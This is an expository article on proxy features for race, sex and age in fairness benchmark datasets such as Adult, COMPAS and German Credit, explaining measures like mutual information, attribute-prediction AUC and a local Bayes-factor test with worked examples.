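# Proxy features for race, sex and age in fairness benchmark datasets

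## What a proxy feature is, and which datasets are used to study them

Researchers in fair machine learning study whether models that predict things about people, such as who will repay a loan or commit another crime, treat some groups worse than others. They test their methods on a few public datasets. Most are tables with one row per person and one column, or feature, for each recorded fact, such as age, job, schooling or number of past offences. Race and sex are usually included. A model learns from the rows to predict one chosen column, the outcome.

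Deleting the sex column before training may not stop a model from treating men and women differently, because other columns can still reveal a person's sex. Adult, a table from a 1994 US census survey, has a "relationship" column for each person's place in the household. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) counted 19,715 men and one woman under "husband", and 2,328 women and three men under "wife". These two values identify the sex of about 22,000 people almost without error.

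Race, sex and age are *protected attributes*, characteristics for which law or ethics forbids or restricts unequal treatment. For example, an employer may be forbidden to reject an applicant for being a woman. A *proxy* is a feature, or set of features, from which one can partly or wholly infer a protected attribute. In a city whose neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, zip code is a proxy for ethnicity. A *simple proxy* works alone, as "husband" does for sex. A *complex proxy* is several features that reveal the attribute only together. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, since many graduates are women, and age alone is weak evidence too. Together they can reveal sex, because anyone who attended the school and is too old to have been there after girls were admitted is a man.

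*Fairness through unawareness* means training a model without the protected attribute in the hope that this makes it fair, as when a bank drops the sex column from its loan records and changes nothing else. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of competing definitions, calls this "blindness" and notes that few researchers favour it, because a learning algorithm can infer the missing attribute from the other columns. Weerts and colleagues give another reason: if the outcome differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference.

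To see whether a model's decisions differ between groups, researchers often compute the *demographic parity difference*, the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the difference is 0.15. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, call it statistical parity and write it as

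P(ŷ = + | non-protected group) − P(ŷ = + | protected group),

where ŷ is the prediction and + the "positive" class. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal rates. The sign needs care. In the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS the positive class is rearrest, which is nobody's idea of a favourable result, so the −0.34 that Le Quy and colleagues got from a simple model there means that it flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones. The measure also ignores what people went on to do. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would still show a gap if the groups repaid at different rates.

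### Capacity and use

When people call zip code a proxy for race, they may mean that one can guess race well from zip code, or that a particular model relies on zip code in place of race. Tschantz separates these claims. *Proxy capacity* is how well one can recover the protected attribute from the proxy, a property of the data that exists before anyone trains a model. *Proxy use* is how much a particular model's predictions depend on the proxy.

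Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show the difference between a feature's capacity to predict race and its use as a proxy for race. They imagine a bank and four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black, so zip code predicts race equally well whatever the bank decides. If the bank accepts applicants only from the two white areas, it is using zip code as a stand-in for race. If it instead accepts applicants from one white area and one Black area, perhaps the two suburban ones, its decisions depend entirely on zip code and not at all on race.

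A bank could hide its use of race by accepting only keen applicants from white areas and only lukewarm ones, who are less likely to take the loan, from Black areas. If half the applicants in each group are keen, approval rates are equal and the demographic parity difference is zero, even though the bank is sorting people by race. A gap between groups does not prove proxy use, and proxy use can occur without one.

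Weerts and colleagues give two reasons why a trained model may not use the information a proxy carries about a protected attribute. The proxy may be unrelated to the outcome, so an algorithm that selects predictive features is unlikely to use it. Or other features may predict the outcome better, and an algorithm that penalises complexity will keep those and drop the proxy. Tschantz adds a third reason, which is the form of the model. If the protected attribute equals the product of two columns, a model that can only add columns together will reconstruct it poorly, even though the data contain all the information needed.

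Capacity and use both come in degrees. In a dataset with enough columns, nearly every column correlates a little with race, and some algorithms put a small weight on every column they get. An auditor who checks only whether capacity and use exist will find them almost everywhere, so Tschantz suggests focusing on the features where they are largest. Capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with a protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. Several of the standard datasets cover one county, one bank or one year, so a proxy in one of them may not be a proxy elsewhere.

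### A narrower view

Some writers think proxy discrimination requires more than capacity and use. Tschantz's example of a test for the genetic variant behind sickle-cell anaemia supports this view. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test has some capacity for race, and a model that predicts the disease will depend heavily on the test. Yet calling the test a proxy for race seems odd, because it predicts the disease by detecting the variant that causes it.

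*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) counts a neutral-looking practice as proxy discrimination only when its usefulness comes, at least in part, from its link to a protected group. The paper gives the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family connection to those cancers. If the model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. If the model included race instead, membership should predict claims as well as before, provided that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial gap in life expectancy.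 African Americans pay more in this example, and the law may object to that on other grounds, but under this definition the insurer is not using membership as a proxy for race.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the same view with car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men. A model that is given neither sex nor any direct measure of careful driving may use part-time work, which predicts safer driving only because more women than men work part-time.

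One test for a proxy is to add the protected attribute back and check whether the model still relies on the suspect feature. Tschantz explains why this test can mislead. When two features are equally informative, ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, gives half the weight to each. When trained on only one of them, it gives that feature the full weight. Each feature then looks like a proxy for the other, and only knowledge from outside the data can settle which one is the proxy.

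Most benchmark studies therefore measure proxies in the broad sense, which requires only the dataset. Whether a feature is a proxy in the narrower sense remains an open question, and researchers answer it differently for the same columns. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) computes a "fair risk score" from features it counts as relatively fair: education in Adult, prior offences in COMPAS, credit history in the German Credit data, and a physical-health score in a medical survey. Other researchers consider some of these columns, especially prior offences, among the most likely proxies.

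### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on proxies comes from seven datasets. The sizes below are for the original files, and most are taken from Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source and year | Size | Outcome | Usual protected attribute | Features suspected as proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US Current Population Survey, 1994 | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age | Relationship, marital status, occupation; native country for race |
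| Folktables | American Community Survey, yearly; released 2021 | Depends on state and year chosen | Income, employment, public health insurance, change of address, commuting time | Sex, race | Occupation, relationship, marital status |
| COMPAS | Court and jail records, Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | 7,214 defendants | Rearrest within two years | Race, sex | Prior offences, juvenile record, age |
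| Communities and Crime | US census and police survey, 1990; FBI crime data, 1995 | 1,994 communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Black share of residents | Share of children with two parents at home, share born to unmarried parents |
| German Credit | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 borrowers | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age | Credit history, length of employment, housing |
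| Law School | Survey of 163 US law schools, 1991 | 20,798 students | Passing the bar exam | Race, sex | Admission test score, undergraduate grades, family income |
| MEPS | US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, 2015 and 2016 | Differs by survey year | Use of health care | Race | Insurance, out-of-pocket spending, health scores |

Communities and Crime and Folktables work differently from the other datasets. Each row in Communities and Crime represents a place, so its proxies describe the make-up of a neighbourhood or town rather than any one person. Folktables is a family of prediction tasks that Frances Ding and colleagues built from census data to replace Adult, and the user chooses the state, year and outcome. MEPS is the least familiar of the seven. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes its contents as medical care, health insurance and out-of-pocket costs, and includes both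 survey years among its five benchmarks.

A few datasets are used far more than the rest. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 papers, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35, Communities and Crime in 26 and Law School in 17, while more than a hundred datasets appeared only once. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that the same three datasets were the most used in software engineering research, with Adult in 48 studies, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30.

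Fabris and colleagues attribute this mostly to history. Some of the field's founding papers used these datasets, and the news organisation ProPublica made COMPAS famous in 2016 with an investigation of racial bias in the risk scores that courts were using. Researchers with new methods then had an incentive to report results on the same datasets, which made them more standard still. The datasets also record actual people and decisions, include protected attributes, and contain differences in outcome between groups that researchers can study. They are convenient too. *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues, 2024) points out that the pace of computer science conferences leaves little time for choosing data.

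### What critics say

Critics of Adult object to its age and its purpose. Fabris and colleagues note that predicting income from a census form has little social use. Both accuracy and fairness results also shift with the arbitrary $50,000 threshold, which was a high income in 1994. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) avoids this problem in its Folktables task by setting the threshold at the median, about $38,000. For the study of proxies, the dataset's age is the larger worry, because the link between occupation and sex in a 1994 survey may not hold today.

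The outcome recorded in COMPAS is rearrest, which depends on where and whom the police arrest as well as on who offends. The record of prior offences has the same problem. A model can therefore satisfy a fairness measure on this data and still be unfair with respect to actual offending. Fabris and colleagues also report clerical errors and a flaw in how the dataset counts recidivism over time, and they cite advice from Michelle Bao and colleagues not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

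German Credit has the worst defect for studying sex. The file stores sex and marital status in a single column, and the documentation that circulated for years had the codes wrong. One value covers single men as well as women who are married, divorced or separated, so nobody can tell which borrowers were women. Fabris and colleagues list many papers that extract "sex" from this column anyway. Le Quy and colleagues do the same and count 310 women out of 1,000. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still uses sex as the protected attribute, seven years after the corrected version came out. Any estimate of how well the other columns predict sex in this file actually measures how well they predict a mixture of sex and marital status. Only the results for age are worth keeping, because age does not have this problem.

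Even the size of a dataset can vary between papers. COMPAS has 7,214 rows in its original form, 6,172 after the cleaning that Le Quy and colleagues apply, 5,278 in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, which keeps only Black and white defendants, and 5,050 in *Where to Intervene?*. Fabris and colleagues attribute these differences to the lack of a standard way to prepare the file. Two papers may therefore report different proxy strengths on COMPAS because they analyzed different sets of defendants.

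Replacements have been hard to find. Legast and colleagues searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for open, reasonably recent European data in table form, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person concerned. Only one dataset qualified, a set of Portuguese school records, and it showed almost no gap between boys and girls. They then ran the same bias-reduction method on Adult, COMPAS and the school data and got markedly different results on each, so a conclusion drawn from one benchmark may not hold on another.

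So far, researchers have mostly used Folktables alongside the older datasets rather than in place of them. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs its main tests on 120 tasks built from Folktables' newer census data, then uses Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and other datasets to check that the results hold elsewhere.

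## How to measure the protected information in a feature or set of features

Researchers use three methods to measure the protected information in features. Some compute the statistical association between one feature and the protected attribute. Others train a separate model to predict the attribute from all the other features. A newer test checks whether members of one group cluster at any single value or range of a feature. These methods can give different results for the same feature, mostly because they average over different things.

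### Association between one feature and the attribute

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If an attribute A divides people into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(A) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when the groups are equal in size. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and base-two logarithms give it in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). The mutual information between a feature X and the attribute is

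I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X),

where H(A | X) is the average entropy that remains once one knows X.

The relationship column in Adult is a good worked example because Weerts and colleagues give its full counts by sex. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Relationship | Women | Men | Share women | Entropy of sex left (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 0.0% | 0.001 |
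| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 46.7% | 0.691 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 | 45.8% | 0.690 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 44.5% | 0.687 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 76.6% | 0.544 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.010 |
| Everyone | 16,192 | 32,650 | 33.2% | 0.635 |

The entropy of sex is 0.635 nats when a person's relationship is unknown. Knowing that someone is a husband or a wife leaves almost no uncertainty about their sex. Knowing that someone is "not in family" leaves 0.691 nats, more than the initial entropy, because that category is close to half women and half men. The average remaining entropy, weighted by the number of people in each category, is 0.364 nats. The mutual information is 0.635 − 0.364 = 0.271 nats, the figure that Weerts and colleagues report.

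They describe mutual information as running from 0, for independent variables, to 1, for interchangeable ones, but its maximum is the entropy of the protected attribute. They remark that none of their scores is close to 1, but no score for sex could be, because even an exact copy of the sex column would score only 0.635 in this table. The relationship column removes 43 per cent of the uncertainty about sex, which is a lot for one column. The maximum also changes with the attribute. Race in Adult has an entropy of about 0.55 nats, so native country's score of 0.094 for race is about 17 per cent of the maximum.

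The table also shows how accurately relationship alone predicts sex. The best rule is to guess "woman" for people labelled as wives or unmarried and "man" for everyone else, which is right for 37,706 people, or 77 per cent. Always guessing "man" is right for 67 per cent. The gain is only ten points, even though relationship identifies the sex of 22,000 people almost without error, because nearly 20,000 of them are husbands, and always guessing "man" already gets them right.

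Dividing mutual information by an entropy gives a score from 0 to 1, but the result depends on which entropy is used. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) divides by the joint entropy of the feature and the attribute, so a score of 1 means each determines the other exactly. The relationship feature then scores only 0.15 for sex, because it also records much that has nothing to do with sex, such as whether a person is the householder's child, and this extra detail lowers the score. The 43 per cent figure is a more direct measure of how much the feature reveals about sex.

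*Cramér's V* starts from the counts one would expect if the feature and the attribute were unrelated. About 6,500 of Adult's husbands would then be women, and the table has one. The chi-squared statistic, χ², squares the gap between the actual and expected count in each cell, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Then

V = √(χ² / (n × m)),

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. For relationship and sex V is 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two numerical variables follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Between two yes-or-no columns its size equals Cramér's V. With a numerical feature it can fail badly: if the women in some file were all in the middle of the income range, the correlation between income and sex could be close to zero.

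The protected information in a whole dataset is not the sum of its columns' scores. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) divides the information that two variables hold about a third into what only one of them holds, what both hold, and what is available only by combining them. Its example of the last kind is a secret key and an encrypted message, which are useless without each other. Similarly, if two columns hold independent coin flips and the protected attribute records whether the flips differ, each column has zero mutual information with the attribute, but together they determine it completely. Adding the scores of two nearly identical columns instead gives too high a total, because it counts the same information twice.

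### Prediction from all the features together

Training a model to predict the protected attribute from one or more other features deals with both problems. The model is trained on some of the rows and then scores the people in the rest. The *attribute-prediction AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Relationship alone, with its six categories ranked by their share of women, gives an AUC of 0.86 for sex. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not rise just because one group is large. In a file that is 95 per cent white, a model that always answers "white" is 95 per cent accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

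Weerts and colleagues recommend this approach for complex proxies. In their example of the boys' school, an analyst who suspected the problem could create a column for people who attended before girls were admitted. A decision tree that predicts sex from school and years since graduation would find the combination without that column. They advise measuring capacity with the same type of model as the deployed one, so that the test can detect the kinds of pattern the deployed model could use.

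Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, gave the idea a legal meaning. Disparate impact is the American term for a neutral-looking practice with very different results for different groups. US employment guidance has a rule of thumb for it, the 80 per cent rule: there is cause for concern if the protected group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the other group's. Their measure of prediction is the *balanced error rate*, the average of the classifier's error rates in the two groups:

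BER = ½ [P(guess protected | other group) + P(guess other | protected group)].

Guessing at random gives 0.5, and so does giving everyone the same answer.

The link to the 80 per cent rule comes from running a selection decision backwards. Suppose an employer selects a share β of the protected group and a share s of the other group. An observer who sees only the decisions guesses that everyone selected belongs to the other group and everyone rejected belongs to the protected group. The observer is wrong about β of the protected group and 1 − s of the other, so the balanced error rate is (β + 1 − s)/2. At the edge of the 80 per cent rule s = β/0.8 = 1.25β, and the rate becomes

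½ − β/8.

If an employer hires 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the threshold is 0.45. If it hired 40 per cent of women and more than 50 per cent of men, someone could predict sex with a balanced error below 0.45 by guessing that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. So if nobody can predict sex from the applicants' features with an error below 0.45, no rule based on those features that hires 40 per cent of women can break the 80 per cent rule by favouring men.

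The relationship column fails this test by a wide margin. The rule that minimises balanced error labels everyone except husbands as women. It mislabels one woman and 40 per cent of the men, for a balanced error of 0.20. The earlier rule has a balanced error of 0.33, yet it classifies more people correctly overall (77 per cent against 74). An auditor who tunes the classifier for overall accuracy will therefore understate the risk.

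The certificate is weakest when few people are selected. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5, the balanced error of random guessing, and the test can no longer rule out disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers β. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier with a balanced error arbitrarily close to 0.5 can still have disparate impact. For example, if an employer hires 1 per cent of men and no women, predicting sex from its decisions gives a balanced error of 0.495.

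Failure to predict a protected attribute can also result from a weak predictor. Feldman and colleagues present their argument as a game in which Alice runs the selection algorithm and Bob checks it. If Bob cannot predict the protected attribute, Alice's algorithm is fair only "with respect to Bob". Someone with a better classifier might still predict it, and in the paper's experiments better classifiers were more sensitive detectors.

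### Looking for one revealing value

An average over a whole group can miss a rule that harms only part of it. Weerts and colleagues cite *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of their sex, but that was enough for direct discrimination.

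Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test that is meant to catch such cases. It flags a feature if any region of its values concentrates a group. For a column of categories, each category is a region. For a numerical column the analyst cuts the range into pieces, for example ten with equal numbers of people. In each region R one computes the share of people who belong to the group, Z = 1, and takes the largest share. The feature is a proxy if

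max P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T.

The threshold T has to allow for the size of the group. A region that is 40 per cent Asian would be remarkable in Adult, where Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3 per cent, while a region that is 40 per cent female would not be. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule says that the odds of belonging to the group, for someone in region R, equal the overall odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, B, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. If π is the group's share of the whole population, the odds are Bπ/(1 − π), and turning them back into a probability gives

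T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19 and π = 0.2, the group's share is 3.8/4.6 = 0.826. A Bayes factor of 19 corresponds to a 95 per cent share when the groups are equal in size. Requiring a 95 per cent share for every group would make the features that reveal small minorities the hardest to flag, because a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population would need a Bayes factor of about 614, while a group that makes up 80 per cent would need only 4.75. Fixing B at 19 lowers the required share for the 3 per cent group to 37 per cent.

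For women in Adult the threshold is 0.904, and "wife", at 99.9 per cent women, passes it. The test also shows which value reveals which group, which mutual information does not. Sharma found that being Asian or Pacific Islander has higher mutual information with birth in the United States (0.035) than with birth in the Philippines (0.019). Birth in the United States is evidence against belonging to the group, but mutual information counts evidence in either direction. Only birth in the Philippines passes the threshold, because 95 per cent of those born there are in the group.

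The test relies on the largest of many shares, which is partly due to chance, especially in small regions. All 23 people in Adult who were born in Laos are Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to show much. Sharma leaves out any value with fewer than 30 people and compares the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share. The data don't determine how finely to divide a numerical feature or what B should be. Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of features that lenders already regard as acceptable, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points, which would build current lending practice into the standard. Sharma works at Upstart, an American online lending company that paid for the research and has patent applications pending on some of the paper's methods. The paper also proposes a way to alter flagged features instead of deleting them.

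Lenders usually do not record race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the measured group shares less accurate. In Sharma's example, an estimator gives members of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, so a region that is 95 per cent that group appears to be 86 per cent. The analyst can lower the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails when the feature being tested, such as zip code, was used in the estimate. The benchmark datasets mostly record race directly, so their users seldom face this problem. A more serious limitation for them is that the test covers one feature at a time and so can miss complex proxies.

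### The measures side by side

Sharma compared the local test with the older measures on artificial data, where the true link between feature and group was known. Each run had 10,000 records, with 20 per cent in the group. In the "smooth ramp", membership becomes steadily more likely as the feature rises. In the "local pocket", the likelihood jumps within one tenth of the population near the middle of the range. The "rare value" is a yes-or-no column in which 1 per cent of people have a yes, nearly all of them in the group. The figures are for the strongest link tested, a Bayes factor of 100.

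| Feature | Local statistic | Mutual information (nats) | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The local statistic is above 0.9 in all three cases, while the AUC on the pocket stays near 0.52, barely better than chance, at every strength in the published results. Part of the reason is how Sharma computed the AUC. For a numerical feature the score is the feature's own value, so the AUC can reflect only a trend that runs in one direction. At this strength the pocket contains about 48 per cent of the group and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, so a classifier that could single out the middle of the range would reach an AUC of about 0.74. Mutual information also detects the pocket, at 0.147 nats, or about 29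 per cent of the uncertainty about group membership. The pocket is a fair argument against measuring protected information by correlation or by ranking people on raw values, but a weaker one against measuring it by how well a flexible model predicts membership.

The older measures have more trouble with the rare value. It marks out less than 5 per cent of the group, so even the best possible classifier could not get an AUC above about 0.52. The averages are correct, but about a hundred people in 10,000 can still be identified almost with certainty. Whether that counts as a strong proxy depends on whether one cares about how the model treats the group overall or what it can do to those hundred people. The local statistic can also miss a proxy. When Sharma set the link at exactly the strength the test is meant to catch, a Bayes factor of 19, the statistic averaged between 0.74 and 0.81 on the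 three features, just short of the 0.826 threshold.

### Comparing datasets

The attribute-prediction AUC is the most useful of these measures for comparing whole datasets, because it covers all the features and has the same scale in every dataset. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) computed it for five of the standard datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted columns, on 80 per cent of each dataset and repeated this ten times. They treated marital status in Adult as a protected attribute alongside sex.

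| Dataset | Attribute and groups | Features available | AUC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status: married, not married | All other columns | 0.989 (0.001) |
| Communities and Crime | Race: white, other communities | 127 columns | 0.985 (0.007) |
| Adult | Sex: men, women | All other columns | 0.935 (0.003) |
| German Credit | Age: over 25, 25 or under | 17 columns | 0.794 (0.038) |
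| COMPAS | Race: white, Black defendants | 8 columns | 0.694 (0.014) |
| Folktables (employment) | Race: white, everyone else | 15 columns | 0.682 (0.011) |

By this measure, sex is much easier to predict in Adult than race is in COMPAS. The relationship column alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.86, and adding the other columns raises it to 0.935. Marital status is even easier to predict, because the relationship values "husband" and "wife" practically restate it. Ceccon and colleagues treat an AUC above 0.9 as a sign of very strong proxies and one below 0.7 as a sign of weaker ones. They found that deliberately corrupting outcome labels harmed the disadvantaged group more in the datasets with strong proxies.

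This measure also predicts how methods for reducing bias will behave. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) computed it for 44 datasets using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They applied seven bias-reduction methods to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and tested which properties of the data best predicted each method's effect on the gap in true positive rates between groups. The predictability of the protected attribute mattered for all seven methods, but least for adversarial debiasing. This is surprising because adversarial debiasing trains a model against an opponent that tries to guess the attribute, so one might expect it to be the most sensitive.

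### What changes the figure

The number for a dataset depends partly on the analyst's choices, most importantly which columns to keep. COMPAS gets 0.694 from eight columns: age, sex, prior offences, the degree of the charge, three measures of time in custody or jail, and the COMPAS risk category. The records also contain defendants' names. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) fed first and last names into a neural network trained on Florida voter rolls and predicted whether a defendant was Black with an AUC of 0.86. Few people would put names into a risk model, so 0.694 is the relevant figure for most purposes, but it applies only to those eight columns, not to the whole COMPAS file.

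The 0.985 for Communities and Crime has the opposite problem. Ceccon and colleagues take their set-up from *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), which puts a community in the minority class if one fifth of its white percentage is smaller than its Black, Asian and Hispanic percentages combined. That paper kept six features, including the white percentage. Ceccon and colleagues kept 127 of the file's 128 columns, so the percentages that define the label are almost certainly among the features that predict it. If so, much of the 0.985 is simple arithmetic, and it does not show that family structure or income reveals a community's racial make-up nearly as well as the relationship feature reveals sex.

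How races are grouped can change the result even when the columns stay the same. In the same crime data, Le Quy and colleagues describe the more common practice of calling a community "Black" if the column for its Black share exceeds 0.06, which gives 1,038 Black communities and 956 others. Predicting that label is a different task from predicting white against everyone else. Merging groups can also hide a strong proxy. Suppose one column perfectly identifies a group that makes up a tenth of the "everyone else" class in Folktables but gives no information about anyone else. Used alone, that column would raise the AUC only from 0.5 to 0.55.

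A small sample makes the estimate noisier. German Credit has 1,000 borrowers, so each test set in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment holds 100 people, of whom about 19 are 25 or younger. The AUC for predicting age has a standard deviation of 0.038 over the ten runs, against 0.003 for sex in Adult, so a single run could easily give 0.75 or 0.83. A small sample also probably makes the estimate too low, because a classifier needs enough examples to learn a rare pattern. Folktables covers millions of people, but Ceccon and colleagues used a 1 per cent sample, which leaves fewer examples of the smaller racial groups.

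The type of classifier matters because, as in the local pocket example, a logistic regression given a numerical column can use only a steady trend, while a random forest can pick out a range in the middle. The random-forest figures from Simson and colleagues therefore can't be substituted for those in the table, even for datasets with the same name. A high AUC on unseen rows is good evidence that the columns contain the protected information, but a low AUC shows only that a particular classifier, with a particular number of rows, did not find it.

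Researchers may clean the same file differently, or start from different files that share a name. Simson and colleagues had to list COMPAS as three datasets and German Credit as four. Their software's default settings also affect the AUC. For example, it keeps only the commonly used columns and merges protected groups into a majority and a minority. Users can change these settings, but two people who keep the defaults will at least be measuring the same thing.

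## Census income data: occupation, relationship and marital status

Occupation often appears in lists of typical proxies. Sharma, for example, names it beside zip codes and surnames as a neutral-looking feature that can carry the same information as a protected attribute. In Adult, occupation gives some information about sex, though less than two other columns do, and very little about race.

Weerts and colleagues computed the mutual information of six of Adult's categorical columns with sex and with race. The table gives each score and its share of the maximum, which is the entropy of sex or race.

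| Column | Sex (nats) | Share of maximum | Race (nats) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.271 | 43% | 0.017 | 3% |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 18% | 0.012 | 2% |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 16% | 0.012 | 2% |
| Type of employer | 0.013 | 2% | 0.007 | 1% |
| Education | 0.005 | 1% | 0.001 | under 1% |
| Native country | 0.002 | under 1% | 0.094 | 17% |

Occupation removes about 16 per cent of the uncertainty about a person's sex, which makes it a moderate proxy. Marital status removes a little more, and relationship removes a little under three times as much. Occupation is a weak proxy for race, about as weak as marital status and much weaker than native country.

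Most of Adult's 14 occupations lean towards one sex without determining it. Sharma's test, which looks for single revealing values, flagged only private household service, where 94 per cent of the 242 workers are women. These workers make up about 1.4 per cent of the women in the file. The job accounts for only 0.004 of occupation's 0.099 nats, so nearly all of the column's information comes from milder imbalances in the other occupations. The test flagged no occupation for any racial group. Sharma also tested Adult's numerical columns, which the table leaves out, and found no revealing ranges.

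Occupation may still matter more than its rank suggests, because it can help predict sex where relationship does not. Relationship reveals the sex of husbands and wives, but it is little help for most of the other 26,795 people in the file, 52 per cent of whom are women. A model would need other columns to separate men from women in that group, and occupation is an obvious candidate. This may partly explain why all the columns together predict sex better than relationship alone.

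### Marital status and a quirk of the sample

Marital status ranks above occupation mainly because of whom Adult includes. Of the 22,379 people in the file who are married to a civilian, 89 per cent are men, and this category alone accounts for 0.101 of the column's 0.112 nats. In the country as a whole, about half of married people were women, because no American state recognised same-sex marriage in 1994, so the category would carry almost no information about sex in a representative sample.

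Adult has more than eight husbands for every wife, probably because its creators kept only people with more than $100 of adjusted gross income, a figure from tax returns. A couple who file together have a single figure, which probably ended up on the husband's record. Le Quy and colleagues describe a larger file, KDD Census-Income, which comes from the same survey in 1994 and 1995 and uses a person's total income instead. It is 52 per cent women, compared with 33 per cent in Adult.

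The quirk also affects rankings based on correlation. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) reports that the two attributes most correlated with sex in Adult are being a husband and having a spouse in the armed forces. The first fits Sharma's figures, which give it a correlation of 0.58. The second is probably a mislabelling of having a civilian spouse, which has a correlation of 0.43, since very few people in the file have a spouse in the armed forces. If so, the second-strongest correlate in this list is largely a product of the filter.

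### Proxies by definition and proxies by custom

The relationship values "husband" and "wife" indicate sex by definition, so they would identify it in any population where they were used. The few exceptions in Adult are probably clerical errors.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a model may directly discriminate under European law if it gives someone a worse result because they are recorded as a husband or a wife. European courts often ask whether a person would have been treated differently but for the protected attribute. A husband who had been a woman would have been recorded as a wife, so the two values are "almost certainly inextricably linked" to sex. A company generally cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that the feature predicts well.

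Occupations are not defined by sex. The definition of private household service, for example, does not exclude men, and about 14 of the 242 workers in that category in Adult are men. Occupation is a proxy for sex because schooling, hiring, custom and the division of work at home lead men and women into different jobs. These causes vary between countries and decades, so the strength of the proxy does too.

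Occupation can indicate sex even when the data record only the level of a job. In the 2001 Dutch census dataset, Le Quy and colleagues found that 62.6 per cent of men held a high-level occupation, against 32.7 per cent of women. The dataset is split evenly between the sexes, so guessing "man" for everyone in a high-level job and "woman" for everyone else is right 65 per cent of the time. The mutual information between occupation and sex is 0.045 nats, or 6.5 per cent of the maximum. Education does not explain the whole difference. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend on which, and occupation was still linked directly to sex as well as to education and economic status. Researchers normally use this dataset to predict occupation, so occupation is the outcome here, whereas it would be a proxy in an income model.

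Weerts and colleagues discuss a causal definition of proxies by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in which a feature can be a proxy only if the protected attribute influences it. Occupation would probably qualify as a proxy for sex, because being a woman affects which jobs a person is steered towards and offered. Native country would probably not qualify as a proxy for race, because a person's race does not cause them to be born in Vietnam. Race and native country both depend on where the person's ancestors lived. A purely statistical measure cannot distinguish these two cases.

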